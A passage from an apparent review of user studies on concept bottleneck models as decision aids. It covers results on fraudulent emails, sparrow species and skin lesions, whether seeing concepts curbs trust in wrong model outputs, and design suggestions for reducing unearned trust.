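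The study is small, with eight groups among the blackjack players. It measured trust by how often people and the model agreed, but they can also agree because both are right. The skin model's last step was a small nonlinear network, so the experts were not reading linear weights. Only seven of the 12 experts and 23 of the 52 blackjack players who could change concept scores did so. This matters because Furby and colleagues found that people had to interact with the model several times to understand its decisions.

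Larger studies have found more favourable results. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested 705 people on two tasks, telling fraudulent emails from legitimate ones and telling two species of sparrow apart, using models whose last step was a logistic regression over six concepts. Each person classified ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly. Some people worked alone, some saw only the model's label, some also saw which concepts it had detected, and some could change those concepts and see how the label changed.

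On the emails, people working alone were right 76% of the time. Those who saw only the model's label reached 81%, and those who saw the concepts reached 83%, whether or not they could change the concepts. The differences among the three kinds of support were not significant. But when the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. Here the concepts made people less likely to follow a mistaken model, contrary to what the critics fear.

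That result is less certain than the size of the study suggests, because each person saw only two misclassified emails, from a pool of six, and the p-value was 0.047. Across both tasks, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models improve decisions only when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts, and actively interact with the model. They also found signs that wrongly detected concepts reduce trust. If so, people notice bad scores, at least when they can see for themselves whether a concept is present.

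Most people can tell whether a street photograph shows a lane marking, but only a trained person can tell whether a skin lesion has an atypical pigment network. Unearned trust is therefore probably most likely when non-specialists are shown specialised concepts. The analyst can reduce this risk by overlaying each concept map on the image, showing the concept's contribution beside it, and stating how often the concept's score was wrong on test images. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making users question the output before they accept it, for example by asking why it might be wrong. Before seeing the weights, a reviewer of a segmentation mask could mark one region where a listed concept looks wrong, or confirm that there is no such region.
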